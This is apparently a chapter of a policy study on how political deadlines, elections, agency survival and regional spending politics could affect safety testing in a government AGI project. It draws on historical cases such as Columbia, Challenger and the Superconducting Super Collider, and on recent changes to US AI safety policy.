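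## Political deadlines: timing studies and accident investigations

A deadline is one of the most likely reasons an official would waive a safety test. In the extended ownership model, a strong enough deadline removed a state laboratory's advantage over a contractor, but the deadline was set outside the model.

### Elections and delayed harm

"The Political Business Cycle" (1975), by the economist William Nordhaus, offers one explanation for such deadlines. In his model, a government chooses the unemployment rate. Low unemployment pleases voters at once, the inflation it causes builds up slowly, and voters remember recent months best. A government that wants to win will therefore accept high unemployment early in its term, lower it before the election and deal with the inflation afterward. Nordhaus looked for this pattern in nine countries and found it strong in Germany, New Zealand and the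 United States, and weak or absent in the other six.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model if a release brings immediate credit and the harm from poor testing appears later. Suppose another month of testing lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, an accident would do the public 1,000 units of harm, and the delay would do 5. Waiting prevents 20 units of expected harm, so the laboratory should wait. If only one accident in ten would come to light before the election, a president who cares only about votes counts just 2 of those units, less than the 5 from delay, and releases the model. If every accident would come to light before the election, that president waits too. Elections can therefore make a project safer when the harm is quick and visible.

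### Money that expires

Most federal agencies face a smaller deadline every September 30, when the fiscal year ends and they lose the right to commit unspent money. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, argue that an agency holds money back early in the year because it doesn't know what it will need later, then spends whatever is left at the end, even on projects worth less than they cost.

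For example, suppose an agency splits $100 between two half-years. Spending *x* in either half is worth α√x, where α is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and the agency learns each α only when that half begins. It spends $20 in the first half if α is low and about $69 if α is high, or $45 on average. It spends the remaining $55 in the second half, when each dollar buys about 21 percent less value.

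Liebman and Mahoney studied 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7 percent of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them he got a call from the East at 9 p.m. every September 30, asking whether he could use the three hours left in his time zone.

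To measure quality, they used the government's ratings of 686 large information technology projects, which combine cost and schedule records with the judgment of each agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) reports that in the published version of the study, 25.79 percent of last-week projects received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3.04 percent of the others.

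The Justice Department can carry unspent technology money into the next year, and its projects showed neither the year-end rush nor the drop in quality, although this evidence comes from one agency with few contracts. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that Congress could give an agency with this freedom 87 cents on the dollar and get the same value.

An AGI project might not have a September rush. Weapons programs, which have long planning horizons and special appropriations, showed very little of it, and the USCC wants multiyear contracts for AGI. Liebman and Mahoney dropped the two largest technology projects from their analysis, partly because those projects were too prominent to represent normal budgeting, and their purchase data exclude classified contracts. A state AGI project would probably be enormous and partly classified. The ratings also measure how well a project was managed rather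 than how dangerous it was.

### Chinese coal mines during political meetings

*The impact of political cycle* (Nie, Jiang and Wang, 2013) studied monthly coal-mine accidents in China's provinces from 2000 to 2010. Officials badly want calm during the "two sessions", each province's main annual legislative meetings. Accidents and deaths fell significantly during these meetings, and they fell further where media exposure was stronger and where the vice governor in charge of safety might get another term.

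Officials seem to have achieved this by holding down production, without making the mines safer. An accident during the meetings would have been especially embarrassing, so they had a strong reason for caution, but only for a few weeks. An AI laboratory could similarly suspend its riskiest tests before an election and run them all afterward.

Part of the drop may be due to underreporting. Yang, Krul and Sims point out that many Chinese mining accidents never reach the official figures, and officials have the most to gain from hiding an accident during the meetings.

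A permanent reward for safety might do more than a few weeks of attention. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that worker death rates were two to three times as high in politically connected Chinese companies as in others. The gap was smaller in provinces where regulators' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. Here too, some of the improvement could be concealment, because regulators who need low figures for promotion have a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

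### Columbia and the space station

On January 16, 2003, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) traced part of the accident's background to the scheduled launch of Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004.

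That date came from a 2001 cost-saving plan that limited the shuttle to four station flights a year. Managers thought the date was realistic and assumed they could move it if necessary. But the station was late and over budget, and NASA had to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress. The shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's administrator every month, and typically more than half their slides were about the days of slack left before Node 2. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date.

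By late summer 2002, NASA needed to launch ten flights in under 16 months. In September it changed the dates of four other launches but kept the date for Node 2. Managers gained days by scheduling work over holidays, planning a third shift and cutting back some tests. By December they had no slack left and expected to be one to two months late, but they still kept the Node 2 date.

Foam had also come off the tank in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's. NASA had classified every earlier loss it noticed from the same spot as an "in-flight anomaly", a more serious category than the "action" managers assigned this time. The action was due after the next launch, and its due date later slipped past Columbia's launch as well. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the same spot would not shed foam again. CAIB found two losses that NASA had missed and put the rate of foam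 loss from that spot at about one mission in ten.

While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, wrote that the October argument for continuing to fly had been "lousy". Most of her questions about the new foam strike were about what it meant for the next launch. Managers declined to request images of the wing.

Senior managers denied that there had been undue pressure, but many employees described it, and CAIB believed the employees. CAIB was more cautious about the accident itself, concluding that the date "may well have subtly influenced" the handling of both foam strikes. Foam had been coming off since at least 1983, and NASA had grown used to it long before anyone chose February 2004, though the date probably made that habit harder to break. A laboratory with a release date could fall into the same habit by listing a worrying test result as something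 to investigate after the release.

### Challenger and the White House

After the shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, many people suspected more direct pressure. President Ronald Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address that evening, and according to rumors, NASA had planned a live link with the crew. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned everyone with a key role in the launch decision under oath and took sworn statements from others. They all denied any outside pressure. Those who would have arranged a live link said there had been no such plan, and NASA did not schedule these links during a flight's first 48 hours. The commission concluded that NASA officials had made the launch decision alone.

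Reagan appointed the commission, and anyone who had taken an improper call had a reason to deny it. Still, the rumors came from anonymous sources, and the commission found no evidence for them.

The Rogers Commission did find that NASA's own schedule had created pressure. NASA had advertised the shuttle as cheap and routine, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986, although spare parts and training time were already short. The flights were so close together that staff could not study one before approving the next. On January 19, 1986, four days after the formal review that cleared Challenger, inspectors found erosion in a rubber seal on one of the previous flight's boosters.

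A seal of the same kind failed on Challenger. A project manager had waived a launch restriction over these seals for six flights in a row without the top officials knowing. Those officials also didn't know that the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its engineers still objected after their managers withdrew that advice. The commission thought the officials would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

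Investigators of an AGI accident might also look for a White House order to meet a deadline and find none. A director who had promised Congress a timetable years earlier would already be under pressure to keep to it.

### Missile defenses by 2004

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004), President George W. Bush announced on December 17, 2002, that he had ordered the Defense Department to begin fielding a defense against long-range missiles, with initial capabilities in 2004. The Missile Defense Agency aimed for September of that year, weeks before the presidential election. The timing fits Nordhaus's theory, but the administration justified the program by citing the missile threat, and the date alone doesn't establish the motive.

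In February 2004, GAO reported that the Missile Defense Agency had not flight-tested any component in the form it would deploy. GAO's April report, *Missile Defense* (2004), called for better testing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, GAO expected in that report that the system's effectiveness would be "largely unproven" when it went on alert. The Pentagon's test director warned of "tremendous pressure" on the test schedule.

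The agency installed interceptors in Alaska and California, but SpaceNews later described the system as more than a year behind schedule for going on alert. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that contractors exceeded their fiscal year 2005 budget by about $458 million, or 14 percent. GAO also reported that the main element had no successful intercept test between 2002 and fiscal year 2006. The agency had designed, tested and built the system at the same time, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes an extensive program to refit the early interceptors.

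Auditors and critics published their warnings before the deadline, and the administration went ahead anyway. The main risk was that the interceptors would miss, but an untested AGI could itself cause harm.

### Three reactors by July 4

More recently, in May 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to bring at least three test reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. A reactor reaches criticality when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. The date had no technical basis, and Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, call it "self-set".

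World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* explains that the developers used the Department of Energy's own authorization process and did not need a commercial license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The department therefore had to meet the president's deadline and also decide whether each reactor was safe to start.

NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had also rewritten internal safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. The new orders cut hundreds of pages of security requirements and loosened protections for groundwater. The department said removing unnecessary rules would not jeopardize safety, while critics such as the physicist Edwin Lyman saw the changes as dismantling proven safeguards.

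Five reactors reached criticality over the summer:

| Reactor | Company | Date in 2026 | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | June 4 | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30 | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | By July 4 | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Groves | Oklo | August 5 | Reactor Pilot Program |

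On July 1, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had met the goal. Its count included Unity, which came under a separate initiative and whose maker is not among the ten pilot companies listed in the department's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive*. Aalo-X then brought the pilot program's own total to three, so the department met the deadline on either count. Seven of the ten companies missed the deadline. Oklo was a month late, and the department welcomed its reactor just as warmly in *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

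Mark-0 and Unity reached criticality in zero-power tests, which produce almost no heat. The Department of Energy (2026) described the Mark-0 test as confirmation that the reactor can operate safely, and it expects later reactors to generate electricity from 2027. But such a test can't show how a reactor copes with heat, which is what makes most reactor accidents dangerous. It also puts few people at risk, so the order's loose wording may have helped safety by letting companies meet the deadline this way. A director could likewise use the USCC's loose definition of AGI to meet a deadline with a low-risk test.

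Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for ClearPath, a group that promotes clean energy, say the goal proved conservative. Commercial licensing will be the harder test. According to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*, the administration hopes the test data will speed up that licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would then have to catch anything the department's reviewers had missed in their hurry.

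### Political and commercial dates

AI companies have deadlines too. A rival's coming release may push a company to launch early, and a company short of cash may want a new model to show investors before a funding round. But in a commercial race, each month of delay does about as much harm as the last, while under a fixed political date, delay does no harm until the schedule has no spare time left.

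Suppose that a company loses 8 for each month of delay, while an official loses nothing for delay before a deadline but 60 for missing it. To isolate the effect of timing, suppose also that both would bear the full harm of an accident. At any stage, the company will run a month-long test that prevents an expected harm of 20, but not one that prevents an expected harm of 5. The official will run both tests if there is time before the deadline, but will skip any test that would mean missing it. This is a serious weakness in an AGI project, because some of the most important tests need a finished model and so must come late.

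The dates also differ in who can move them:

| Date | Who can move it | Who pays for a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential election | Nobody, in practice | The incumbent, who goes to the voters without the promised success |
| End of the fiscal year | Congress, by letting agencies keep unspent money | The agency, which loses the money |
| Node 2 launch | NASA's leaders | NASA, in support from the White House and Congress |
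| July 4 reactor goal | The president | The president and the department, in embarrassment |
| Response to a rival's release | The company's chief executive | Shareholders, through lost sales |
| Funding round | The company and its investors, while the cash lasts | Existing shareholders, through worse terms |

The shuttle program also carried satellites for paying customers, and its record offers some evidence that commercial dates are easier to move. Customers asked for new launch dates when they had technical or financial trouble or when the market changed. NASA generally agreed, and it never charged the penalties it could have. These dates didn't involve a race against a rival, so AI companies may find their own dates harder to move.

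A fixed deadline is dangerous even without politics. NASA planned to launch two spacecraft toward Jupiter in May 1986 with a new booster, Centaur, and missing the launch window would have meant waiting about a year for the planets to line up again. Because of the rush, NASA did not approve safety improvements for the first two boosters. After the Challenger accident, it allotted more than $75 million for those improvements.

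Most political dates can move, and missing one may have milder consequences than officials fear, as the late missile system and Oklo's late reactor suggest. But the person who can move the date is usually several levels above the engineers who know it should move. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that nobody at NASA wanted to be the one to say "We can't make that date."

An agency can protect itself by publishing a safety condition in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration did with its vaccine rule of October 2020. The Challenger commission wanted NASA to list the inspections that staff must complete after each flight before launching the next shuttle. An AI laboratory could require its staff to explain every serious incident with one model before training the next.

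## Cancellations and reversals after elections: survival data and program histories

A rule like that would last only as long as the people in charge wanted it. An election can replace them within a few years of a project's start, and their successors may cut, reorganize or shut down the project.

### How long agencies last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tracked 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 no longer existed by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis reports 62 percent. Herbert Kaufman had found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 agencies had disappeared, but his sample left out any agency both created and abolished between 1923 and 1973.

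Lewis defines termination broadly, counting both agencies that lost all their functions and those whose name, location and functions all changed. The work usually continues elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Transportation Department.

Lewis then estimated what raises an agency's hazard rate, which is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. His coefficients give these multipliers:

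| Condition | Yearly risk, compared with an agency without it | Significant at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the founding | 1.7 times | Yes |
| Different House majority than at the founding | 1.3 times | No |
| President and Congress from the same party | 2 times | Yes |
| Country at war | 2.6 times | Yes |
| Agency temporary by design | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Agency created by statute | 0.5 times | Yes |
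| Agency has its own line in the budget | 0.9 times | No |

Founding an agency by statute therefore slightly more than offsets the effect of one unfriendly president. The risk is highest when unified control of government passes from one party to the other. Lewis puts the increase in that case at 236 percent, apparently by adding the separate percentages. But the effects multiply in this kind of model, so his coefficients imply a risk almost five times as high as under friendly politicians and divided government.

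These figures may not apply well to an AGI laboratory. Lewis left out research institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and an AGI laboratory would probably be more like those than like an ordinary agency.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) asked at what age an agency is most likely to be closed. In their model, politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare, visible failures. Closing it is expensive and hard to undo, so they wait for more evidence. The risk of closure starts low, rises as failures come to light, and falls once the weaker agencies have been closed.

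They tested this on 395 agencies from the same data. The odds of termination were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, although in the year-by-year estimates that difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. The paper gives the peak as five years in its abstract but 12 in its conclusion. The estimates for years 2, 5 and 12 are nearly equal, so the exact peak is uncertain. A project that began in 2027 would be about two years old when a new president takes office in January 2029.

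If politicians learn this way, they would learn little about a classified laboratory, and the first failure they heard of might be a very bad one. The laboratory's managers would have an extra reason to hide early incidents, because a publicized failure can get an agency closed. Congress, for example, abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis.

Carpenter and Lewis also found, contrary to the usual view, that agencies survive longer when the government runs large deficits. Closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay and in concessions to its supporters. The deficit effect weakens when they control for the number of new agencies, but if it holds, large deficits would give an AGI project some protection from closure.

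A program can also end while its agency survives. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programs set up between 1971 and 2003 and found that terminations and restructurings were common. A Congress was most likely to end, cut or transform a program when its partisan makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that enacted the program. In an AGI project, a new majority could keep the laboratory but end its testing program.

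### Staff who disagree with the president

Most federal employees stay when the president leaves. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees, who hold about 0.24 percent of positions, were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The share of Democrats in the career civil service changed little.

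This continuity has a drawback, because many officials work for a president they oppose. Spenkuch and colleagues examined 1.08 million contracts for services and works, comparing the same procurement officers in years when the president came from their own party and in years when he did not. In the mismatched years, cost overruns were higher by about 1 percent of the contract's initial value, or 6 percent of the average overrun. The effect came mostly from contracts of $25,000 or more, where it was 1.8 percent of the value. Contracts expected to take at least 148 days also ran later in those years. The effect on overruns was about the same size after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush and after Donald Trump replaced Obama.

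Mismatched officers did not have heavier workloads or visibly harder contracts. In surveys, federal employees reported working harder and feeling more attached to their agency's mission when their party held the White House. Spenkuch and colleagues therefore think morale is the most likely explanation.

The extra 1 percent is small, and it concerns cost overruns rather than accidents. But a safety tester's effort is harder to check than the cost of a contract, so a drop in motivation could go unnoticed for longer. The personnel data also leave out names in some sensitive departments, including Defense, where an AGI project might well be located.

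Turnover is higher among senior staff. Spenkuch and colleagues cite research by Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis that found more departures among the most senior civil servants in a new president's first year, especially in departments whose staff tended to disagree with him. In an AGI laboratory, the people who leave could be the ones who remember why a model failed a test two years earlier and what the team did about it. AI researchers can also leave more easily than most civil servants because companies would pay them far more.

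### From Constellation to Artemis

In January 2004, President George W. Bush told NASA to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. The resulting program, Constellation, included two new rockets and a capsule called Orion. In 2009, an expert panel led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, reported that the program could not meet its goals without roughly $3 billion more a year. President Obama proposed cancelling it in February 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion. The change of president made the cancellation easier, but Constellation was already underfunded.

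Many in Congress objected to ending Constellation, and an existing budget law barred NASA from stopping work on it during the dispute. NASA's inspector general estimated that by February 2011 the restriction could cost up to $215 million for work the agency might otherwise have cancelled or cut back. In October 2010, Congress had already passed a law that kept the Orion capsule and ordered a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. The rocket was due by the end of 2016 but first flew in November 2022.

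The shuttle made its last flight in July 2011 with no replacement ready. Its contractors laid off thousands of people, and American astronauts depended on Russian rockets until 2020. Constellation would not have closed that gap completely, because the Augustine panel did not expect its first rocket to carry a crew before 2017. The known losses from cancelling Constellation are money, time and experienced workers, and no accident has been traced to the decision.

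In 2017, President Donald Trump directed NASA to return astronauts to the Moon. In March 2019, Vice President Mike Pence moved the planned landing from 2028 to 2024, which would have been the last full year of a second consecutive Trump term. President Joe Biden kept the program, by then called Artemis, though NASA missed the 2024 date. Artemis was the first American plan since Apollo for sending people to the Moon that survived a change of party in the White House.

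The Artemis program survived, but NASA cancelled some of its hardware. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) reports on an inspector general's memo about the cancelled equipment, which describes huge cost increases and delays. NASA had been on track to pay nearly half a billion dollars for a single stage adapter. These problems are enough to explain the cancellations without an election.

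The latest changes to Artemis may have made it safer. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the crewed landing had moved to 2028 to reduce operational risks (Ingrassia, 2026, *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia*). NASA plans to test the docking of three spacecraft in Earth orbit in 2027 before approving the four-astronaut trip. It will also wait for tests before choosing between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*). New leaders can add safeguards as well as remove them. But the new date still falls within Trump's term, so any further delay could push the landing into his successor's.

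### Federal AI safety policy since 2023

In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department then set up the AI Safety Institute to test models and write guidance. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished a rule it had proposed for regular reporting.

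The institute survived, but its first director left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Lewis would not have counted this as a termination, because the center stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

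The center became less stable in 2026. A new director lost the job within days of being hired in April (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and in November the center still had no permanent director.

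It also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In the ABC News report, two anonymous former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

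The executive order was revoked because of the 2024 election, which is probably also why the institute dropped "safety" from its name. The election doesn't explain the 2026 departures, which all happened under the same president. If the executive can abolish a safety office at will, the office can lose its leaders and influence in any year, not only after an election.

In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Going by Lewis's estimates, that would make the center harder to abolish. But a president could still leave the top job empty, and the center could keep withholding its reports unless Congress required it to publish them. The safety unit of a state AGI laboratory would need the same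 guarantees.

### Finishing before the next president arrives

Officials who expect their successors to cancel a project have a reason to finish it first. Suppose that success is worth *B* to them, that a successor would cancel the project with probability *p*, and that skipping the last round of tests adds expected harm *D*. Finishing now is worth B − D to them. If they wait for the tests, they can expect (1 − p)B. They will therefore skip the tests whenever

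pB > D

With B = 100 and D = 30, they hurry once the chance of cancellation exceeds 30 percent. If they count only half the harm, they hurry once it exceeds 15 percent. The same calculation applies to a company in a race, where *p* is the chance that a rival finishes first.

Departing officials also have to choose commitments that their successors can't easily reverse, and regulations are often easy to undo. The Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip exports in its last full week. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. A successor can't recall model weights that the government has published, and would struggle to remove a model from weapons and intelligence systems that depend on it. An official who wanted the AGI project to outlast an election would therefore be tempted to deploy its models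 widely, which is especially risky if they are poorly tested.

People who want to preserve safeguards can use the same tactic. Lewis doubts that creating a separate agency is enough, given how often agencies end, and suggests that detailed statutes, administrative procedures or budgetary devices may last longer. For an AGI project, Congress could require by statute that every model undergo certain tests before it leaves the laboratory. Officials would then be less able to hurry, whatever they expected from the next election.

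### When an election stops a dangerous project

Reversals can also be good for safety. Voters who believe a state AGI project is too dangerous can elect a president who promises to end it. They don't choose who runs a company, although they can elect legislators who would regulate it.

In November 1969, ten months after taking office, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since the Second World War, and ordered the stockpile destroyed. He had not campaigned on the issue, but as a new president he could order a review of a program he had not started and had no need to defend.

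President Jimmy Carter tried to stop the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee in 1977 because he feared that breeder technology would spread nuclear weapons material. Congress kept funding it, and Ronald Reagan supported it, but Congress ended it in 1983, when its cost had become harder to defend. In 1993, Congress cancelled the partly built Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, even though President Bill Clinton wanted to keep it.

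Political scientists have long argued that agencies become harder to abolish as they build ties with the groups they serve. Carpenter and Lewis's results don't support the simplest version of this argument, in which an agency is most at risk just after it is created. But an AGI project with contractors, military users and thousands of employees would have strong defenders. They would protect experienced safety staff from a hostile president, and could also keep a dangerous project going when voters want it cancelled.

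Protection from cancellation therefore lowers *p*, which gives officials less reason to rush before an election, but it also makes the election less useful as a way to slow or stop the project. Congress could try to separate these effects by making the safety rules hard to repeal while leaving the laboratory easy to close. Even then, closing the laboratory might only move its work to another agency, as usually happens, and the trained model would still exist.

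Companies reverse their safety commitments too. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most capable models need. The new version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

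Those conditions are more careful than Trump's revocation of the 2023 order, which came with no replacement safeguards. But the company wrote them and can change them again without a vote or public hearing. A president can revoke an executive order just as quickly, while repealing a safety statute takes a majority in both chambers of Congress, and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

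## Regional politics of money and sites: spending and voting data

A project that employs people in most congressional districts can win a majority in Congress more easily than one that employs people in a few. In the shared-cost model, this makes programs too large. Voting and spending records give some idea of how often it also keeps failing programs funded.

### Programs that outlived their purpose

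In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) examined six federal attempts to develop commercial technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuels from coal, and solar cells. They compared each program's costs and benefits with Congress's later funding decisions, and used roll-call votes to study which members voted to continue funding.

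Linda Cohen told an interviewer (Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*) that only the satellites had passed a cost-benefit test, though she also considered the solar program a technical success. The point of a research program is to find out whether something will work. She called the other four failures because the government learned that they probably wouldn't work and didn't change course, not because they failed to make money.

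The case for Clinch River rested on fast-growing demand for electricity, scarce uranium and a booming market for ordinary reactors. By 1975 all three had changed, yet the project continued for another eight years, with subcontracts all over the country. As its costs rose, the government cut smaller research projects on breeder technology that might have been useful later. Shuttle overruns took money from space science in the same way.

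Cohen and Noll's explanation is partly about scale. Few legislators notice a small research program, but many notice a construction project with contracts in their districts, so support can peak just as the evidence becomes unfavorable to the technology. Cohen said scientists had learned that small projects don't last and that they could get stability by proposing something enormous. In an AGI project, safety research would be the small program, and a director whose data centers ran over budget might well take money from it.

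In *The politics of commercial R&D programs* (1991), Cohen and Noll point out that a public sponsor would normally count harm to outsiders, such as pollution, which a company has little reason to consider. Their six cases suggest that this advantage weakens once a program has enough contractors, but they do not argue for leaving everything to companies. Six large programs are a small sample, and the book has no matching set of private projects to show how often companies persist with their own failures.

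### What the president's party gains

The political scientists Berry, Burden and Howell, who found that a change in Congress often ends programs, also tracked federal spending by House district. *The President and the Distribution of Federal Spending* (2009) covers $20.8 trillion of spending outside defense from 1984 to 2004. It concentrates on programs whose spending varies widely between districts, which leaves out most of Social Security and Medicare.

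In an earlier version of their paper, Berry and colleagues compared the federal money each district got in years when its representative belonged to the president's party with what it got in other years. The data contain 979 switches between the two, 760 caused by a new president and the rest by a new representative. A district got 4 to 5 percent more when its representative was from the president's party. For an average district, 5 percent was about $27 million a year. Members who had won narrowly got about 8 percent more, while committee chairs and members of the Appropriations Committee got no measurable advantage. In the published version (Berry et al. 2010), they used 24 years of data, added counties, and again found an advantage for the president's party and none for committees.

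This is probably because the president proposes the budget and officials under the president choose many of the grant recipients. *Presidential Particularism*, a working paper on project grants in 2009 and 2010, found the same pattern. But Boone, Dube and Kaplan (2014), in *The Political Economy of Discretionary Spending*, found no substantial political targeting in the 2009 stimulus law, one of the largest spending bills in American history. Party leaders and swing voters in Congress got no extra money from it.

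An average over hundreds of grant programs is a poor guide to which district would win a single huge laboratory, and the data exclude defense spending, which an AGI project might fall under. Still, any favoritism in choosing the project's sites would more likely come from the White House than from congressional committees. The favored districts would also change with the president, so a new administration would have some reason to build the next sites elsewhere.

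Congress sometimes prevents this by writing the distribution into law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 created a program of regional technology hubs and required at least three in each of the Commerce Department's six economic development regions. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson had proposed something similar in *Jump-Starting America* (2019), hoping that research money would do more good outside a few expensive coastal cities. But the law didn't protect individual winners, and in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew about $210 million that the Biden administration had awarded to six hubs in its last days.

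### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, with a tunnel more than 50 miles around. President Reagan approved it in January 1987. According to Physics Today's *Amazing Race* (1988), the Energy Department received 43 proposals by that September. Twenty-five states submitted qualifying bids, competing for roughly 2,500 permanent jobs and an annual budget of about $270 million.

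The National Academies, which advise the government on science, appointed a committee of 21 experts, who named eight finalists in three months without visiting any of the sites. New York soon withdrew after residents near Rochester objected to losing their homes and some compared the machine to Chernobyl. Texas offered $1 billion toward the cost, but Congress barred the department from considering such offers. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to End Bidding War for $4.4-Billion Nuclear Project* describes the Senate debate over the ban, in which senators split sharply along state lines, with small states on the winning side.

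The department had planned to name its preferred site in July 1988 but postponed the announcement until after the November election. The usual explanation on Capitol Hill was that support for the project would fall as soon as all but one of the competing states had lost. Officials said they needed the time to study the sites.

Energy Secretary John Herrington chose Texas as the site for the Super Collider two days after George Bush, who lived there, won the presidency. In the Los Angeles Times' *Texas Picked for Super Collider*, senators from Illinois and Michigan accused him of playing politics, and he replied that "there are no politics in this." Milans (1989), in *Site Selection Process for the Department of Energy's Super Collider*, told Congress that GAO auditors had no reason to question the choice, although the department couldn't fully document why it had rated Illinois's geology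 so highly despite the high cost of tunneling there.

A leader of the Texas bid, Harden Wiedemann, saw the danger at once. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Texas wins supercollider; now state must woo Congress for funds*, that the project had lost some constituents now that six states were out. Support didn't collapse immediately, though:

| House vote | Official cost estimate at the time | For the collider | Against |
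|---|---|---|---|
| May 1990 | $5.9 billion | 309 | 109 |
| June 1992 | $8.25 billion | 181 | 232 |
| June 1993 | $8.25 billion; GAO expected over $11 billion | 150 | 280 |
| October 1993 | Just under $11 billion | 143 | 282 |

The 1990 vote, recorded in Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 453*, came 18 months after Texas won the site. The Senate rescued the project in 1992 but could not rescue it again after the last vote. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and, according to Time's *The 2 Billion Hole*, dug 14.7 miles of tunnel.

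Support for the collider in that last vote varied by state. AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists everyone who voted to save it. They include 27 of the 29 Texans who voted, but only 8 of the 66 members (12 percent) from the six losing finalist states. About a third of the members from all other states voted to save it, including all seven from Alabama and six of the seven from Louisiana. Tom Bevill of Alabama chaired the subcommittee that funded the project, and a contractor planned to build magnets in Louisiana.

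These counts can't prove that losing the contest turned anyone against the project. Illinois already had Fermilab, a big accelerator laboratory with its own claim on the budget. The cost and the deficit probably hurt the project more than the choice of site. *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* reports a poll by the journal *Science*, which found that most members who had switched sides by June 1993 saw their vote as a mandatory attack on the deficit. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) notes that 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted on the collider opposed it. But Congress kept the space station, which had many of the same problems, and AIP attributes this to the station having more jobs spread over a wider area.

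The money already spent on the Superconducting Super Collider did little to protect it from cancellation. GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose and foreign governments paid nothing. Congress cancelled the project 18 months later.

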